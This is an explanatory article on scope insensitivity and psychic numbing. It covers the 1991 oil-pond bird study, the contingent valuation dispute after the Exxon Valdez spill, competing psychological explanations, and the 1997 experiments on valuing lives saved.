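# Scope insensitivity and psychic numbing: what psychologists and behavioral economists found

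## The oil-spill surveys and the bird study, 1989–1993

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the value people state for a good to change little or not at all when its quantity changes greatly. In the study that made the pattern famous, three groups of American shoppers offered nearly the same average sum to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year from dying in ponds of waste oil. The study came out of a dispute over how much an oil company owed the public for dead wildlife. A related idea is psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used for reduced feeling in the face of overwhelming death. The psychologist Paul Slovic later applied it to indifference toward mass suffering.

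### Pricing wildlife that nobody visits

Economists usually measure what a good is worth to someone by willingness to pay (WTP), the most that person says they would pay to obtain the good or prevent its loss. For a fishing lake, they can check the answer against behavior, since anglers spend money to get there. They have no such check for nonuse value, which people place on things they do not use themselves, such as distant wildlife. Breedlove (1999), in *Natural Resources*, a report for the US Congress, traced the idea to the economist John Krutilla in 1967 and pointed to charitable giving as evidence that such values are real. Economists estimate these values by contingent valuation, a survey method in which they describe a good with no market price, set up an imaginary way of buying it, and ask people their WTP.

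Before 1989, little money depended on the survey answers, because federal rules allowed a claim for lost nonuse value only where nobody could establish a use value. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans would never see that coast, so any loss to them was nearly all nonuse value. That same year, in *State of Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court struck down the restrictive rules and accepted contingent valuation as a way to measure damages, provided that analysts applied it properly and removed upward biases. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write new rules for oil spills.

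The sums could be enormous, because a survey yields a dollar figure per household, which a government can multiply by the number of households in the country. Ten dollars each from 100 million households is a billion dollars.

Within weeks of the spill, Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit in North Carolina. The company paid for the experiments that Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Government lawyers had first retained one member of the team, Kevin Boyle, while Exxon's lawyers had retained Gardner Brown of the University of Washington. Each man preferred the other side, so the parties swapped them. Richard Carson, who became the most persistent defender of contingent valuation, had led the State of Alaska's survey of the spill, so the leading authors in both camps had worked for a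 client. The Exxon team wrote that the company imposed very few constraints and never asked them to reconsider a finding. They also acknowledged that some colleagues doubted their objectivity.

### The bird study step by step

Richard Dunford, one of the team, got the idea for the bird study from a newspaper. He read that more birds had died from landing in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, than from the Exxon Valdez spill. Oil and gas drillers leave their wastewater in these ponds, which attract ducks, geese and cranes because the region is dry and has few wetlands. The setting suited the team because it was simple and far less emotional than a tanker spill. William Desvousges, the lead author, expected contingent valuation to pass the test easily.

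The study tested whether people would pay more to save more birds, as they should if they value birds. The team wrote three versions of a questionnaire that differed only in how many birds died each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each respondent saw one version. The numbers roughly spanned the range of real oil spills, from a pipeline leak near New York that killed an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 birds to the Exxon Valdez spill, for which the lowest official estimate was 260,000.

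In May and June 1991 recruiters stopped shoppers in two malls, one in the suburbs of Atlanta and one in Gainesville, Georgia. The team chose the area because it lies outside the flyway, so that few respondents would ever hunt or watch these birds. They excluded full-time students, who tend to answer with their parents' income in mind. The shoppers filled in the booklet themselves in about ten to twelve minutes. They read about the ponds and a proposed federal rule that would make owners cover them with wire netting. Oil companies would pass the cost on to households through higher prices for fuel and most other things. After a reminder to think about their income, expenses and other uses for the money, respondents were asked "what is the most that your household would agree to pay each year" for netting to prevent about 2,000 (or 20,000, or 200,000) deaths. The team avoided the phrase "willing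 to pay" because it had confused people in trial runs. Some early respondents had also worried about children falling into the ponds, so the team added a line saying that the ponds lie in remote, sparsely populated areas.

Of the 1,205 people who completed a questionnaire, the team kept 855. They dropped 206 who gave no number and 95 who wrote $0 as a protest, for instance because they thought the oil companies should pay. They also dropped 18 who named sums above a quarter of their income or above $10,000, and 31 whose answers a statistical screen flagged for undue influence. These exclusions removed a large share of the sample, 29 percent, but the team reported that other ways of cleaning the data did not substantially change their findings.

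| Birds saved per year | Share of the flock, as respondents read it | Answers kept | Mean WTP | Median WTP | Mean WTP per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The last column is the mean payment divided by the number of birds. The number of birds rose a hundredfold while the mean payment rose by 10 percent, so the implied payment per bird fell by a factor of about 90. The median respondent offered $25 in every group.

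Answers varied widely within each group, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, so the team ran several tests for a real difference that might not show in the means. A rank test, which extreme answers cannot distort, gave p-values between 0.145 and 0.457 for the three pairs of groups. A permutation test gave values between 0.185 and 0.425, also well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team then fitted regressions that accounted for the many zero answers and for respondents' age, hunting and attitudes. In the linear version, the predicted means were $59, $59 and $71, and no pair differed significantly.

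The logarithmic version gave less clear-cut results of $81, $80 and $123. Desvousges and colleagues marked the gap between the largest rescue and each of the smaller ones as significant at the 10 percent level, although one of the two test statistics, at −1.26, falls just short of the conventional cutoff of −1.28. They preferred the linear model because it fitted the data better, and concluded that they could not reject the hypothesis of no difference.

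Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The team calculated in a footnote that, if the means and spread stayed the same, the differences in the linear regressions would become significant with about 1,000 people in the 2,000-bird comparison and about 700 in the 20,000-bird one. They described this as at least doubling the samples, but each regression had only 264 to 271 people, so the increase is closer to three or four times. A larger study might well have found a statistically significant effect of quantity, but the effect would still have been about $12 for 198,000 more birds.

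A companion experiment, which drew far less attention, asked other shoppers in the same malls about oil spills directly. One group valued local response centers that would limit the damage from spills under 50,000 gallons. Another valued the same centers plus regional ones for large spills. The second group's mean valuation was lower, $95 against $144, even though its program included everything in the first. The median was $50 in both groups. When the team instead asked people to accept or reject a fixed price, no statistical test showed greater support for the larger program. Carson later found a flaw in the design. Respondents read that the local centers would prevent 90 percent of the damage from small spills but that the regional ones would prevent only 75 percent of the damage from large spills, so the larger program may have looked less effective. That could explain some of the reversal.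 The bird study doesn't have this problem, because the nets worked equally well in all three versions.

### What the percentages may have done

The bird study has a different problem. Respondents read both the number of deaths and the share it made up of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl, in the words shown in the table. Anyone who thought in shares was judging a tiny fraction, whichever version they read. "Much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent" are hard to tell apart even side by side, and no respondent saw both.

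The team gave percentages as well as raw numbers because, in focus groups for an earlier study, people who received only raw numbers had often worked out the percentage themselves. Giving both seemed the clearest way to convey the size of the problem. The team also anticipated the objection that people might not care much about differences in so small a part of the flock. They replied that real spills usually kill a small part of a population, so a method that cannot detect such differences is of no use for assessing damages from spills.

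That reply works in court, but it does not settle what the respondents were valuing. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, trimmed the top and bottom tenth of answers from the team's data and regressed payment on the percentage of birds saved. Payment now rose significantly, by about $8 for each percentage point, from a base of about $47. On that reading, people responded modestly to the share, valuing saving 2 percent of the birds roughly a third more than saving almost none. Even so, the trimmed payments did not rise steadily from one version to the next, and Carson conceded that anyone willing to accept a quick survey in a shopping mall should probably count the study as evidence of insensitivity.

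Desvousges and colleagues concluded less from their study than later writers have. They were testing "theoretical validity," meaning whether survey answers fit the economic theory that more of a good thing is worth more. The answers failed the test, and the team judged such estimates neither valid nor reliable enough to decide what a company should pay. They did not attribute the failure to a flaw in human values, and said outright that the study did not determine its cause. They also allowed that spills might do real nonuse damage. They wrote that respondents had taken the exercise seriously and tried hard, but seemed to solve the problem in different ways. In the trial runs, people often talked about what they usually gave to charity or about their fair share of the cost.

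### The scope test and the case for the defense

NOAA set up a panel of experts in 1991 to decide whether surveys could measure nonuse value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates, chaired it. Desvousges later recalled discussing the economic issues with Arrow during the work for Exxon. He also testified before the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. So did the economists Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had traced people's answers in such surveys to the "warm glow" of giving. In its January 1993 report, the panel accepted contingent valuation for damage assessment, subject to many conditions.

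The scope test came to dominate the later research, and Desvousges credited the bird study with a large part in that. The test checks whether separate groups of respondents state higher values for larger quantities of the same good. The groups must be separate because a person who prices 2,000 birds and then 200,000 can see that a consistent answer would put a higher value on the larger number, and can answer that way. Boyle, Desvousges and colleagues had used the test against the survey method, but it had become part of that method by the time they published a fuller account of their experiment in a journal in 1994.

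Carson then argued that well-made surveys usually pass scope tests. Hausman and Diamond had written that they knew of no quantitative tests apart from Kahneman's and Exxon's. From the literature, Carson listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups had valued different amounts of a good and the difference was significant at the 10 percent level or better. In 19 of them nonuse value was thought to matter, as with spotted owls in old forests or debris on distant beaches. Carson singled out two large studies that had used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, and both rejected insensitivity at p < 0.001. Carson attributed the failures to small samples, vague descriptions, doubts about whether the larger program would happen, and hurried surveys by telephone or in malls.

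Some of the evidence that survey design causes scope insensitivity is good. One pilot survey on toxic chemicals in sport fish found no difference between a partial and a complete information program, but a difference appeared after the researcher rewrote the survey to be easier to follow. However, passing the scope test means less if a team can keep revising a questionnaire until the groups differ. In another study, Kentuckians offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because they did not believe all the farms could be saved.

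A list of studies that passed the scope test doesn't show what share of all studies passed, though. In *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (2001), Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues worked from 22 studies that they credited to a 1997 review by Carson, and counted four failures and two mixed results. Although most of the studies passed, the researchers found the exceptions troubling, and asked what physicists would make of gravity if one rock in five landed on the ceiling.

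### How much more is enough?

Carson's evidence refutes the claim that survey respondents always ignore quantity. It is much weaker evidence that their responses are even roughly proportional to quantity. Carson was explicit that the test does not specify how large the difference should be, so any reliable increase passes.

Two of the Exxon-funded studies that Carson reanalyzed and reclassified as passing the scope test show how weak a response to scope can be and still pass. In one, by Diamond and colleagues, people offered an average of $28.54 to protect a single wilderness area and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas in the region. The difference is highly significant, but payment rose less than threefold for about ten times the land. In the other, David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their reasoning aloud. Carson fitted a line to the logarithm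 of their answers and found that the number of birds had a significant effect. The line implies that payment roughly doubles when the number of birds rises a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000, so the value per bird drops about fiftyfold.

Diamond proposed in 1993 that theory could be used to predict the size of the change in willingness to pay, as well as its direction. Carson answered that such tests rest on strong extra assumptions. According to analyses by V. Kerry Smith and Laura Osborne and by Michael Hanemann, Diamond had in effect assumed in the bird case that people are indifferent between preventing some number of birds from dying in oil and adding the same number to the population.

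This is the real point of disagreement, and the small percentages support both sides. Economists expect each extra unit of a good to be worth less as people get more of it, but that effect should be slight when even the largest rescue involves 2 percent of the flock. If respondents cared only about the number of birds, saving 200,000 should have been worth close to a hundred times as much to them as saving 2,000, and their answers plainly did not fit that pattern. Hanemann and Smith could reply that people may care about something else, such as stopping a cruel and avoidable kind of death, and that nothing in economics forbids it. That reply is sound, but it makes the survey answers harder to use in court. A court that wants to charge one company for one spill needs something closer to a price per bird than the sum people offer for ending a practice.

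Heberlein and colleagues also questioned the test, but for a different reason. They asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about smaller and larger versions of the same goods, and measured how much people liked and knew about each version. Someone who welcomes 300 wolves in the area may not welcome 800. Someone may also know and love the local chain of lakes but hardly think about the 2,300 lakes in the two surrounding counties. In either case, a person who pays no more for the larger good has not made a mistake. This explanation is harder to apply to the bird study, because few people who want 2,000 ducks saved would object to saving the rest.

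The argument was still unsettled in 2010, when Boyle wrote in a foreword to a new edition of the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues that establishing whether stated values respond to scope "remains a difficult task." He also thought the test with separate groups was harder for people than choosing in a market, where shoppers can normally compare the alternatives side by side. Many researchers had by then moved to choice experiments, in which each respondent compares several options that differ in quantity and price. In one comparison, Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato found more sensitivity to quantity in a choice experiment than in a parallel contingent valuation survey. Boyle added that choice experiments may also overstate what people would really pay by more than contingent valuation surveys do.

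## Competing explanations of why payments ignore quantity, 1992–1999

The scope test can show whether payments rise with quantity, but not why they often rise so little. In the 1990s several researchers, most of them psychologists, proposed explanations and looked for ways to tell them apart. Much of this work started from a short telephone survey that Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch ran in the Vancouver area of Canada.

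### Rescue equipment on its own and in a package

In *Valuing public goods* (1992), Kahneman and Knetsch asked people how much they would pay for a broad public good or for narrower parts of it. One group said what it would pay for a long list of environmental services, including wilderness, parks, clean air, waste treatment and disaster preparedness. The same people then said how much of their total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness and then set aside a part for rescue equipment and personnel. A third group valued only rescue equipment and personnel.

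| Good | Group starting with environmental services (66 people) | Group starting with disaster preparedness (78) | Group asked only about rescue (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 (median $50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

People offered, on average, between $123 and $152 for whatever they heard about first, although the environmental list supposedly included everything else. Offers for rescue equipment also depended heavily on its place in the sequence, averaging $123 when it was presented alone and $14 when it was part of the long list. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that a survey can produce almost any value for a public good, depending on which other goods it is grouped with.

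The similar opening sums are weaker evidence than they look. The median fell from $50 for disaster preparedness to $25 for rescue. *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018) reports that the medians did not differ significantly, while Carson considered the drop to be what an economist would expect. With about 70 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Kahneman and Knetsch also cited an older finding that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more in taxes to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the difference from Kahneman's original graph as about 50 percent, which is more than "slightly" but still a small increase for a whole province of lakes.

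Economists were less troubled by the fall from $123 to $14, because someone who has just paid for a large package has less money left and already has other goods that partly serve the same purpose. V. Kerry Smith severely criticized the quality of the study in 1992, but Carson thought that Smith and most other economists would accept this result. Smith and Glenn Harrison objected to the comparison between groups. The people who valued the environmental list had little reason to think it included the disaster program that the next group heard described at length, so the two groups may have priced different things.

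Still, the drop can be very large. In a similar survey by Michael Kemp and Christopher Maxwell, people valued protection from oil spills off Alaska at $85 when they considered it alone, but at 29 cents when they divided up a sum for environmental programs in general. Economic theory allows a gap of that size, but some economists found such gaps too large to be credible.

### The purchase of moral satisfaction

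Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people answer questions about what they would pay for a public good as if a charity were asking for a donation. They argued that people pay for the moral satisfaction, or "warm glow," of giving, and that a small cause can provide about as much of it as a large one.

Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, illustrated the idea with a question about the most someone would contribute to prevent starvation in Africa this year. If the answer is a purchase price, it is the most the household would pay to have complete famine relief instead of the famine now expected. Hardly anyone would understand the question that way, because people know that some relief will arrive anyway, that it will not reach everyone, and that their own money will barely change the total. Instead, they state how strongly they feel about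 famine relief, so someone could offer the same sum for Ethiopia as for all of Africa without thinking that the rest of Africa doesn't matter.

To test the idea, Kahneman and Knetsch asked people how much personal satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes. The causes with the highest ratings tended to have the highest willingness to pay. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, pointed out that this was a correlation between group averages, which need not hold for individuals. The averages would still correlate if a few people who named very large sums followed their feelings while everyone else followed some other rule. Even a correlation within individuals would not establish why people pay, since they may expect satisfaction from helping a cause because they value what the help achieves.

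Many economists rejected the question of motive. Harrison replied, "I call my utility 'jolly,'" and added that what Kahneman and Knetsch called theirs was their own business. Carson argued that if a person would really pay for a good rather than go without it, the motive makes little difference. This is a fair answer to the claim that moral satisfaction is not an economic value, but it doesn't explain why the payment hardly changes with the size of the good.

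Bishop argued that warm glow does not explain it either, at least in the sense the economist James Andreoni gave the term in 1989. Andreoni wanted to know why people give to causes that governments also fund. In his model a donor may care about the total amount that everyone gives and also about having given personally. Bishop separated these motives with two thought experiments about protecting grizzly bears:

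- A stranger gives in the donor's place, so the total rises by the same amount. Whatever the donor would pay for this outcome is the value of the extra protection.
- The donor gives, but someone else gives less by the same amount, so the total does not change. Whatever the donor would pay for this outcome is warm glow.

A person who cares only about giving would pay the same for a small program as for a large one, but anyone who also cares about bears should pay more for the large one. The warm-glow explanation therefore predicts identical payments only if most respondents are indifferent to the bears. Bishop's argument shows that payments should otherwise rise with quantity, but not by how much. Someone who gets $75 worth of satisfaction from giving and $5 worth from the bears would pay only slightly more for a larger program, and most of the surveys found slight increases.

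Bishop also thought that many critics of the surveys suspected that people enjoy naming generous sums because nobody will collect the money, which is different from Andreoni's warm glow. If the critics were right, the problem should disappear when people spend real money on themselves, but it does not. Ian Bateman and colleagues sold vouchers for a main course and a dessert at a local restaurant, and Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen sold bundles of orange juice, stationery and a disposable camera. Both teams found that the price of an item depended on whether people valued it alone or in a bundle. When Clark and Friesen had the bundles go to charity, the inconsistency disappeared, the reverse of what the critics' explanation would predict. But these experiments tested how bundling affects price, so they do less to explain why people valued 200,000 birds hardly more than 2,000.

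The form of payment matters too. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. The shoppers in the bird study would have paid through higher prices, which people don't think of as a gift, yet the amounts they offered still stayed about the same regardless of the number of birds.

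### Five explanations and eleven experiments

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene worked out where the rival explanations' predictions differed. Their *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (1996) reported 11 experiments. Baron's *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997) explained the reasoning and added evidence from other researchers.

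Baron and Greene treated contribution and warm glow as separate hypotheses, though Kahneman had combined them. According to the contribution hypothesis, people misunderstand the question and think that each dollar they give will add a little to the good, so the size of the whole program seems irrelevant. If so, correcting the misunderstanding should make them more sensitive to quantity. Baron and Greene told respondents that the size of the program was fixed, and that it would go ahead if more than half of the respondents were willing to pay at least their fair share of the cost. Sensitivity to quantity did not increase.

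Warm glow should matter less when people aren't giving anything, but insensitivity to quantity appeared in those cases too. Kahneman and Ritov had found it in ratings of importance and of support for public programs. Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues found it in how people valued safety devices for their own cars, which they would buy for themselves and not as charity. By Baron's account, people valued a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 only 20 percent more than one that cut it by 4 in 100,000.

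The budget hypothesis is closest to ordinary economics. People may have only so much to spend on a type of good, or may care less about each extra unit as they get more of it. Either way, their answers could accurately reflect what the good is worth to them. Baron and Greene tested this hypothesis in several ways.

In three experiments, people were asked how much money they would demand to accept a loss. Budgets don't limit how much money people can receive, so their demands should respond fully to quantity. They might even demand more than twice as much for losing two goods as for losing one. If saving one wilderness matters most and saving a second adds little, people should demand more for losing the last one than for losing the first. Instead, they demanded less than twice as much for losing two goods as for losing one.

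In another experiment, Baron and Greene asked for the most people would pay each year for a car safety device that prevented 1 death, or 10 deaths, per million drivers. They also asked the reverse, naming a price of $50 or $500 and asking how high the risk of death would have to be for the device to be worth that much. If people really value each addition to safety less than the last, both kinds of question should reveal the same exchange rate between money and safety. For example, if ten times as much safety is worth only twice as much money, then ten times as much money should require about 2,000 times as much safety, assuming the pattern holds steadily. Baron and Greene found no such response, and the exchange rates differed greatly between the two tasks. At least one set of answers therefore did not reflect a stable value.

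They also asked how much people would pay, at most, for each death prevented. This price did not depend on whether the device prevented 1 death per million or 10. If each additional death prevented had been worth less to people, they should have offered less per death for the more effective device. A constant price per death implies that people valued preventing ten deaths ten times as much as preventing one. But Baron suggested that they may have ignored the quantity again, giving about the same figure whether the question was about one death, the whole program or each unit of it.

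That interpretation is part of the explanation that Baron and Greene called prominence and Baron later called importance. In this account, people judge how important a type of good is, regardless of amount, and match a sum of money to it. When asked, most people will say that life is more important than money. If then asked whether they would borrow $100,000 to give a random patient one more hour, they feel tricked, because the first question didn't include an amount of life or money. In a 1979 study, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to rate the seriousness of various kinds of death as multiples of a standard sum. The multiples were the same whether the standard was $10,000 or $1 million.

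The prominence explanation predicts that people will respond more to quantity when it is harder to ignore. Baron and Greene found this effect when they asked how much extra tax people would pay to prevent cuts in government programs. The size of the cut affected their answers more when they chose the percentage themselves, within a range, than when the researchers supplied it. It also had more effect when people saw a percentage cut in one program and had to name an equally harmful cut in another.

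A New Zealand study by Simon Kemp and Katherine Willetts supports the same conclusion. They had people rate government services ranging from public pensions, at NZ$4.3 billion, to the national symphony orchestra, at NZ$8 million. One group rated each service's total value and another rated its value per dollar. Both sets of ratings had the same correlation with the logarithm of the cost, 0.55. They should have differed sharply, because a large budget can buy a great deal of total value without making each dollar more useful. Respondents seem to have rated how important pensions or orchestras are, whichever question they were asked.

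Baron and Greene also found some support for the remaining hypothesis, availability, which holds that people forget about other goods of the same type unless something reminds them. They tested it with insurance for organ transplants and for expensive cancer treatments. When people had not seen the rest of the insurance package, they would pay $155 for both kinds of cover together, but a total of $180 for the two priced separately. When they saw the full package first, they would pay $163 and $165. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large answers. The reminder almost closed the gap, but Baron called the effect small. Forgetting about other goods also cannot explain why people ignore a number printed in the question, such as whether 1 person or 10 would die.

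The prominence hypothesis survived because it fit most of these results, including several that contradicted its rivals. It is also less precise than the others. It predicts that drawing attention to quantity will make people more sensitive to it, but not how much more, and almost any change that increases sensitivity can be taken as support for it.

### Dollars as a scale for feeling

Under the prominence explanation, people match money to importance, but this leaves open where the sense of importance comes from. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, traced it to emotion. In their account, an attitude is a tendency to view something with favor or disfavor, and its core is affective valuation, the process that determines whether a thing evokes a good or bad feeling and how strongly. A respondent who offers $50 to save falcons expresses the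 strength of this feeling in dollars, much as another might choose 5 on a six-point scale.

Their main evidence came from Kahneman and Ritov, who recruited 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum in the summer of 1991. The visitors read short headlines about 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon, each with a one-sentence proposal for dealing with it. Some said how much they would contribute. Others rated their political support for the proposal, the importance of the problem, or (for 19 of the problems) the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Kahneman and Ritov then ranked the problems by the average answer to each question. The ranking by payment correlated 0.84 with the rankings by support and by satisfaction, and 0.76 with the ranking by importance. The payment ranking's own reliability was only 0.87, so payments ordered the problems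 almost exactly as support ratings did.

John Payne and colleagues found similar agreement when 190 people answered five surveys of realistic length, a better test than headlines. Kahneman and colleagues also responded to Nickerson's objection. They agreed that averages can mislead, but said they had checked individuals' data, for example by putting everyone's answers on a common scale, and were satisfied that the averages were not misleading here.

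They found the same pattern as in the environmental surveys when they studied jury awards, which consumer theory does not cover. In a study of 899 adults eligible for jury service, some rated how outrageous a company's behavior was in a set of injury cases, some rated how severely to punish it, and others set punitive damages in dollars. The ranking of the 28 cases by dollars correlated 0.80 with the ranking by outrage and 0.92 with the ranking by punishment.

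The museum visitors were mostly comparing different kinds of problems, so none of this yet explains why quantity has so little effect. Kahneman and colleagues explained it as valuation by prototype. Someone who reads about birds dying in oil ponds probably pictures one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The feeling this image evokes determines the payment, and the image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. They used the term "extension neglect" for the general tendency to judge a set by a typical member and overlook its size. In other experiments, people who watched an unpleasant film or held a hand in cold water judged the whole experience largely by a typical moment and gave little weight to how long it lasted.

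The explanation fits the bird study well, but Kahneman and colleagues inferred respondents' mental image of the bird from the survey's wording rather than measuring it. Later experiments on affect tested the role of feeling more directly.

### Could the answers still be ordinary preferences?

Some economists still defended a conventional explanation. Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, argued that people have a hidden demand for goods without a market, and that a good survey can reveal it. Hanemann and others also appealed to substitution. Once one wilderness is safe, saving another may matter less, so a person could sensibly pay little more for ten than for one. In the same journal issue, Diamond and Hausman replied in *Contingent Valuation* that they knew of no survey that had passed an adding-up test. In this test, the amount people would pay for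 two goods together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second if they already had the first.

Diamond and Hausman, with Gregory Leonard, had tested the substitution explanation using three wilderness areas in the western United States. People would pay little or no more to protect all three from logging than to protect one. Substitution could explain this if people placed almost no value on protecting a second or third area once the first was safe. But when the researchers told other groups that one or two areas were already safe, they offered as much for the next area as others had offered for the first. Carson objected that the areas differed in size (1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 million acres) and that payments did rise with acreage once an analysis took the order of sizes into account. That weakens the test, but even the smallest area was more than half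 the size of the largest, so people should still have offered well over the amount for one area to protect all three.

Kahneman and colleagues found the conventional explanations implausible for other reasons. The sums were too small for people to be running out of money. In a drinking water study that Carson himself had described with Robert Mitchell, WTP rose only from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk that a program would remove rose about 600-fold. Reminding people about substitutes had made little difference in several experiments. Kahneman and colleagues also noted that if cleaning a few lakes satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes, polluters would benefit, which is a reason to dislike the substitution argument but not evidence against it. Baron and Greene's results on losses and reversed questions are harder for its defenders to answer, although those experiments did not use the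 long, carefully pretested interviews that Carson recommended.

### Whether better questions would help

Baron called insensitivity to quantity a bias, but he defined bias relative to the survey's purpose. An answer is biased if it does not depend on something that should affect it "given the purposes of measurement," or if it depends on something that should not. A government that wants to know whether a program is worth its cost needs answers that depend on how much the program achieves. Respondents can give biased answers in this sense without being irrational, and the question may be at fault.

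Baron therefore looked for better questions. He doubted that the NOAA panel's preferred format, in which people vote yes or no on a fixed price, would solve the problem. In a large survey by Daniel McFadden, people who named their own price offered 57 percent more for 57 wilderness areas than for one, while the yes-or-no format gave an increase of only 34 percent. Baron preferred to make quantity impossible to overlook. A researcher could ask for payments at many different quantities, or name a sum and ask how much of the good would justify it. The researcher could also have people trade two goods against each other and each against money, check whether the three answers agree, and have people reconsider answers that conflict.

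Kahneman and colleagues, by contrast, thought it naive to expect such small changes in method to overcome broad psychological laws. They accepted that people respond to quantity when a survey draws attention to it and gives them something to compare it with, but they denied that this produces proper economic values. In one experiment they cited, people divided a $40 contribution between a general environmental fund and the recovery of a particular species. The species varied in popularity and in how far its numbers had fallen. Both affected the payments, but a steeper decline added about the same amount for an unpopular species as for dolphins. If people had been valuing the animals saved, the steeper decline should have added more for dolphins, because each extra dolphin would have been worth more to them than each extra member of a less popular species.

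They also thought that some surveys passed the scope test for the wrong reason. Carson's team had found that people would pay more to restore white croaker, kelp bass, bald eagles, and peregrine falcons in Los Angeles Harbor than to restore the two fish species alone. People may have offered more because they liked eagles, without considering how many species the program covered.

Many psychologists believed people construct their values while answering, but Baron argued that it was too early to give up on measuring those values. Someone who cares about wild animals but doesn't know what an oil spill does to sea otters will have to improvise an answer, even though the underlying value is real. Baron's consistency checks would catch the adding pattern that Kahneman and colleagues found, because it gives inconsistent rates of exchange, but it is less clear what the corrected answers would mean.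 People who revise their answers until the figures are consistent may have worked out what they cared about all along, or they may only have learned what the researcher considers consistent.

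## The 1997 experiments on saving lives when more are at risk

The bird study changed the size of the rescue, and payments stayed about the same. A set of experiments published in 1997 instead varied the number of people in danger while keeping the size of the rescue fixed. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) reported that people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives were at risk, an effect they called psychophysical numbing. The answers changed a good deal with the number at risk, so people were not simply ignoring quantities. The *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* accepted the paper in December 1996 and published it in 1997.

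### Judging deaths like brightness

The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the stimulus that causes it. In the 19th century E. H. Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it reaches a fixed percentage of the original. If someone holding 100 grams needs 5 more to feel a difference, the same person holding 1,000 grams needs about 50 more. Gustav Fechner turned this into a formula, written as dp ∝ ds/s in *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Dyer and Kolic, 2020). The change in perceived size (p) is proportional to the change in the stimulus (s) divided by the stimulus already there. Adding up these changes gives a logarithmic relationship between stimulus and sensation, so every doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation.

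S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fitted the data better:

ψ = kφ^β

Here φ is the physical magnitude, ψ is the perceived magnitude, k sets the units, and the exponent β is typically below 1. Some studies of brightness give an exponent of 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues applied the same curve to deaths. Suppose one program cuts the deaths in a tragedy from 2,000 to 1,000, and another cuts them from 99,000 to 98,000. With an exponent of 0.5, the perceived size of each toll is its square root. The first program lowers it from 44.7 to 31.6, a drop of 13.1. The second lowers it from 314.6 to 313.0, a drop of 1.6. Both programs save 1,000 people, but the perceived benefit of the first is about eight times as large.

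Kahneman and Amos Tversky had built diminishing sensitivity into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under uncertainty. Its value function measures gains and losses from a reference point and flattens in both directions. If people take zero deaths as the reference point, a rescue moves them back toward zero, where the curve is steepest. A rescue should therefore seem more valuable in a small tragedy than in a large one, and saving the last people in danger should seem more valuable than saving the first. Both predictions assume that people see the rescue as reducing a loss. If they counted lives saved as gains from zero, the number at risk would not affect the rescue's value. Slovic (2024) recalled in *Valuing life* that he ran to Tversky and said "This is terrible" after first seeing the curve.

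The most direct evidence for such a curve came from Summers, Slovic and two colleagues, who studied how people perceive the death tolls of wars and fitted a power function with an exponent of 0.32. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues took this to mean that a war with nine times as many deaths as another seemed only about three times as large. But an exponent of 0.32 gives a ratio of about two, and a ratio of three would need an exponent of 0.5. Dyer and Kolic also give the exponent as 0.32, so the mistake is probably in the ratio, which would mean people were even less sensitive than Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues said.

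When Summers and colleagues presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that responses were almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths. The smaller figures alone cannot explain this rise, because a power function has the same exponent at every scale. The exponent of 0.32 is therefore specific to one way of presenting war deaths rather than a constant of human perception.

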